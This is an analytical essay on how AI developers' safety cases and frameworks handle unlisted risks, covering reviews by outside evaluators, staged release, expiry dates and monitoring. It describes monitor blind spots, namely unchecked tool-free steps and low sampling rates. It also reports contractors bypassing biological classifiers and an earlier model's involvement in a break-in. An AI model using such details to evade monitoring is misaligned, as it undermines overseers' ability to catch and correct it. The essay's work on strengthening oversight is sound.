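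Public use is good evidence about unlisted routes, because users try things that no evaluator would. But how reassuring a lack of known incidents is depends on how thoroughly people have looked for them. An early version of the same model was responsible for the January break-in, which Anthropic did not find until August, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This does not refute METR's point, which was about public use of the finished model, but it does show that a serious event involving a closely related model could go unnoticed for longer than the weeks METR was counting.

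In October, METR reviewed the part of the August report that contains Claim 7. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a document can find faults in its reasoning, but they are much less likely to discover a contractor platform that its authors forgot.

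Reviewers with more access can look for weaknesses themselves. According to Mowshowitz, a METR staff member who tried to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. This is reassuring about the worst weaknesses, but it also shows that one outsider could quickly find some the company had missed. In November OpenAI began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for secure on-site workspaces, discussions with employees, disputes and publication. The discussions may be the most useful of these, because employees who run a neglected system can tell reviewers that it exists.

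### Company frameworks and the European code

The main written rules differ in how much they allow for error and for risks that nobody listed.

| Rules | How a risk gets on the list | Allowance for error | Unlisted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Someone describes how severe harm could happen and sets a measurable threshold | In practice, OpenAI assumes an ability that it can't rule out | Research on risks that it doesn't yet track |
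| Google DeepMind's framework (2026) | It is among the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm | Alerts that should come before the dangerous level | Research on other areas, monitoring after release |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Four required areas, plus others that the developer identifies | A safety margin for errors in the assessment | Open-ended testing, monitoring after release |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a threat model and measurable thresholds for each kind of risk it tracks. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework therefore covers only dangers that somebody has named and can measure. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five areas for further research and possible tracking, including sandbagging and AI systems that copy themselves, but these are also dangers that somebody has already thought of. Constantin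 (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is now revising the framework.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable ways in which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a critical level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. If a model reaches none of the defined levels, the company treats it as acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to severe harm. This is an inability argument, and it covers only the foreseeable ways of causing harm.

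The framework deals better with underestimated abilities. Google DeepMind sets alerts to go off before a model is likely to reach a critical level, and it may test more often or move the alerts if progress speeds up. It also allows for outsiders working harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doubts that anyone will try much harder than its own staff, and uses its own rate of progress as evidence. Using that evidence is a good idea because thousands of people trying to get useful work out of a model will find methods that a test would miss. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, calls it an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's internal judgement.

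Companies can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories must assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and must also look for other risks. Their tests must include open-ended ones, in which testers explore a model for unexpected behaviour instead of checking for a particular ability.

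The code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that didn't bring out everything the model can do, safeguards that fail, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. Because of the last item, a developer's past errors are a reason for a larger margin on its next claim. Anthropic's February report had four ratings, and the company corrected one of them within six months. One report is too small a sample to give an error rate, but a developer that kept such a record for several years would have a much better basis for its margin than a guess.

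### Remedies that widen the search or limit the damage

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and left more than 40% of the listed hazards "open". Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming such documents "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger instead of confirming that there was none.

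Some AI safety researchers want a separate team to write a risk case against the developer's safety case. This can uncover routes to harm that the developer missed, but only if the team knows things the developer's staff do not, or thinks differently, and has enough access to follow up its suspicions. The developer could ask the team to list routes before reading the safety case, since a team that starts from the developer's eight routes is likely to spend its time arguing about them. The developer could then also measure how much the two lists overlap.

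Conservative thresholds make developers respond earlier to abilities already on their list, but don't add any to it. Whether they help with a route that evaluators missed depends on the safeguards they trigger. Better security for the weights makes every kind of misuse by thieves less likely, including kinds that nobody has imagined, while a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing against a cyberattack. Changing a threshold can also narrow the list. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers only those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz finds substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about a rule that considers no other.

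An expiry date on an inability claim limits how long an error can last, and each renewal is another chance to find a method that evaluators missed. Anthropic's Risk Reports work a little like this, though a safety claim does not automatically lapse if the next report is late. The reports also go out of date quickly. The August report covered events up to July 15 and came out a month later. If time horizons double every 89 days, as one METR estimate suggests, the newest models will handle tasks about four times as long by the time a report is six months old. An expiry date is most useful if permission to use the model ends on that date unless somebody renews the argument.

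In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few people first. Anthropic began using Model 2 internally in places with better controls, and OpenAI offered Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers before widening access. Early users may do things the evaluators did not think of, so the model is tested in more ways, and any damage is limited because few people have access. But trusted testers rarely behave like criminals, so a first stage without incidents is better evidence about accidents and misaligned behaviour than about misuse.

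Monitoring can catch a route the tests missed while somebody is using it, but monitors can depend on the same list of routes as the tests. Anthropic's monitors look for five kinds of behaviour, one of which is anything that contributes to the eight listed routes. They don't check steps in which a model uses no tools, on the theory that such steps can't be dangerous. Mowshowitz suggests giving every output some chance of a random check and flagging anything the monitor does not understand. Both would help with unlisted routes, because neither requires deciding in advance what to look for.

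The chance of catching misbehaviour depends heavily on the sampling rate. Anthropic checks 25% of some kinds of coding work and 0.2% of some other internal traffic. If a model misbehaves ten times in work sampled at 25%, there is about a 94% chance that the sample includes at least one case. At 0.2%, it would have to misbehave about 1,400 times to give the same chance. The monitor then has to detect the problem, and somebody has to act on the warning.

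In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use its models outside their assigned work. They had been able to use Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the path had been open for several weeks because nobody inside the company had noticed, so withdrawing access faster would have made almost no difference.

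| Remedy | Raises coverage? | Limits damage from a missed route? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risk case | Yes | No | The team may share the developer's blind spots |
| Open-ended testing | Yes | No | Nobody knows how much is enough |
| Conservative threshold | No | Only if the safeguards are general | Applies only to listed abilities |
| Expiry date | A little, at each renewal | Limits how long an error lasts | Has no force if use continues anyway |
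| Staged release | Yes, through real use | Yes, while access is narrow | Early users rarely act like attackers |
| Monitoring with a power to withdraw | A little, by revealing surprises | Yes, if somebody notices in time | Fails against sudden harm or stolen weights |

The two kinds of remedy can substitute for each other up to a point. In the earlier example with coverage of 0.8, a failed search left a 4.8% chance of a working route. If monitoring would stop half of such routes before they did serious harm, the chance of an unstopped route falls to 2.4%. Raising coverage to about 0.9 would achieve the same. Monitoring may be the only option when no reviewer could imagine the remaining routes, but it requires more computing. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing a model needs. When a developer relies on monitoring, its reviewers should spend their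 time attacking the monitor and checking who has authority to switch the model off.
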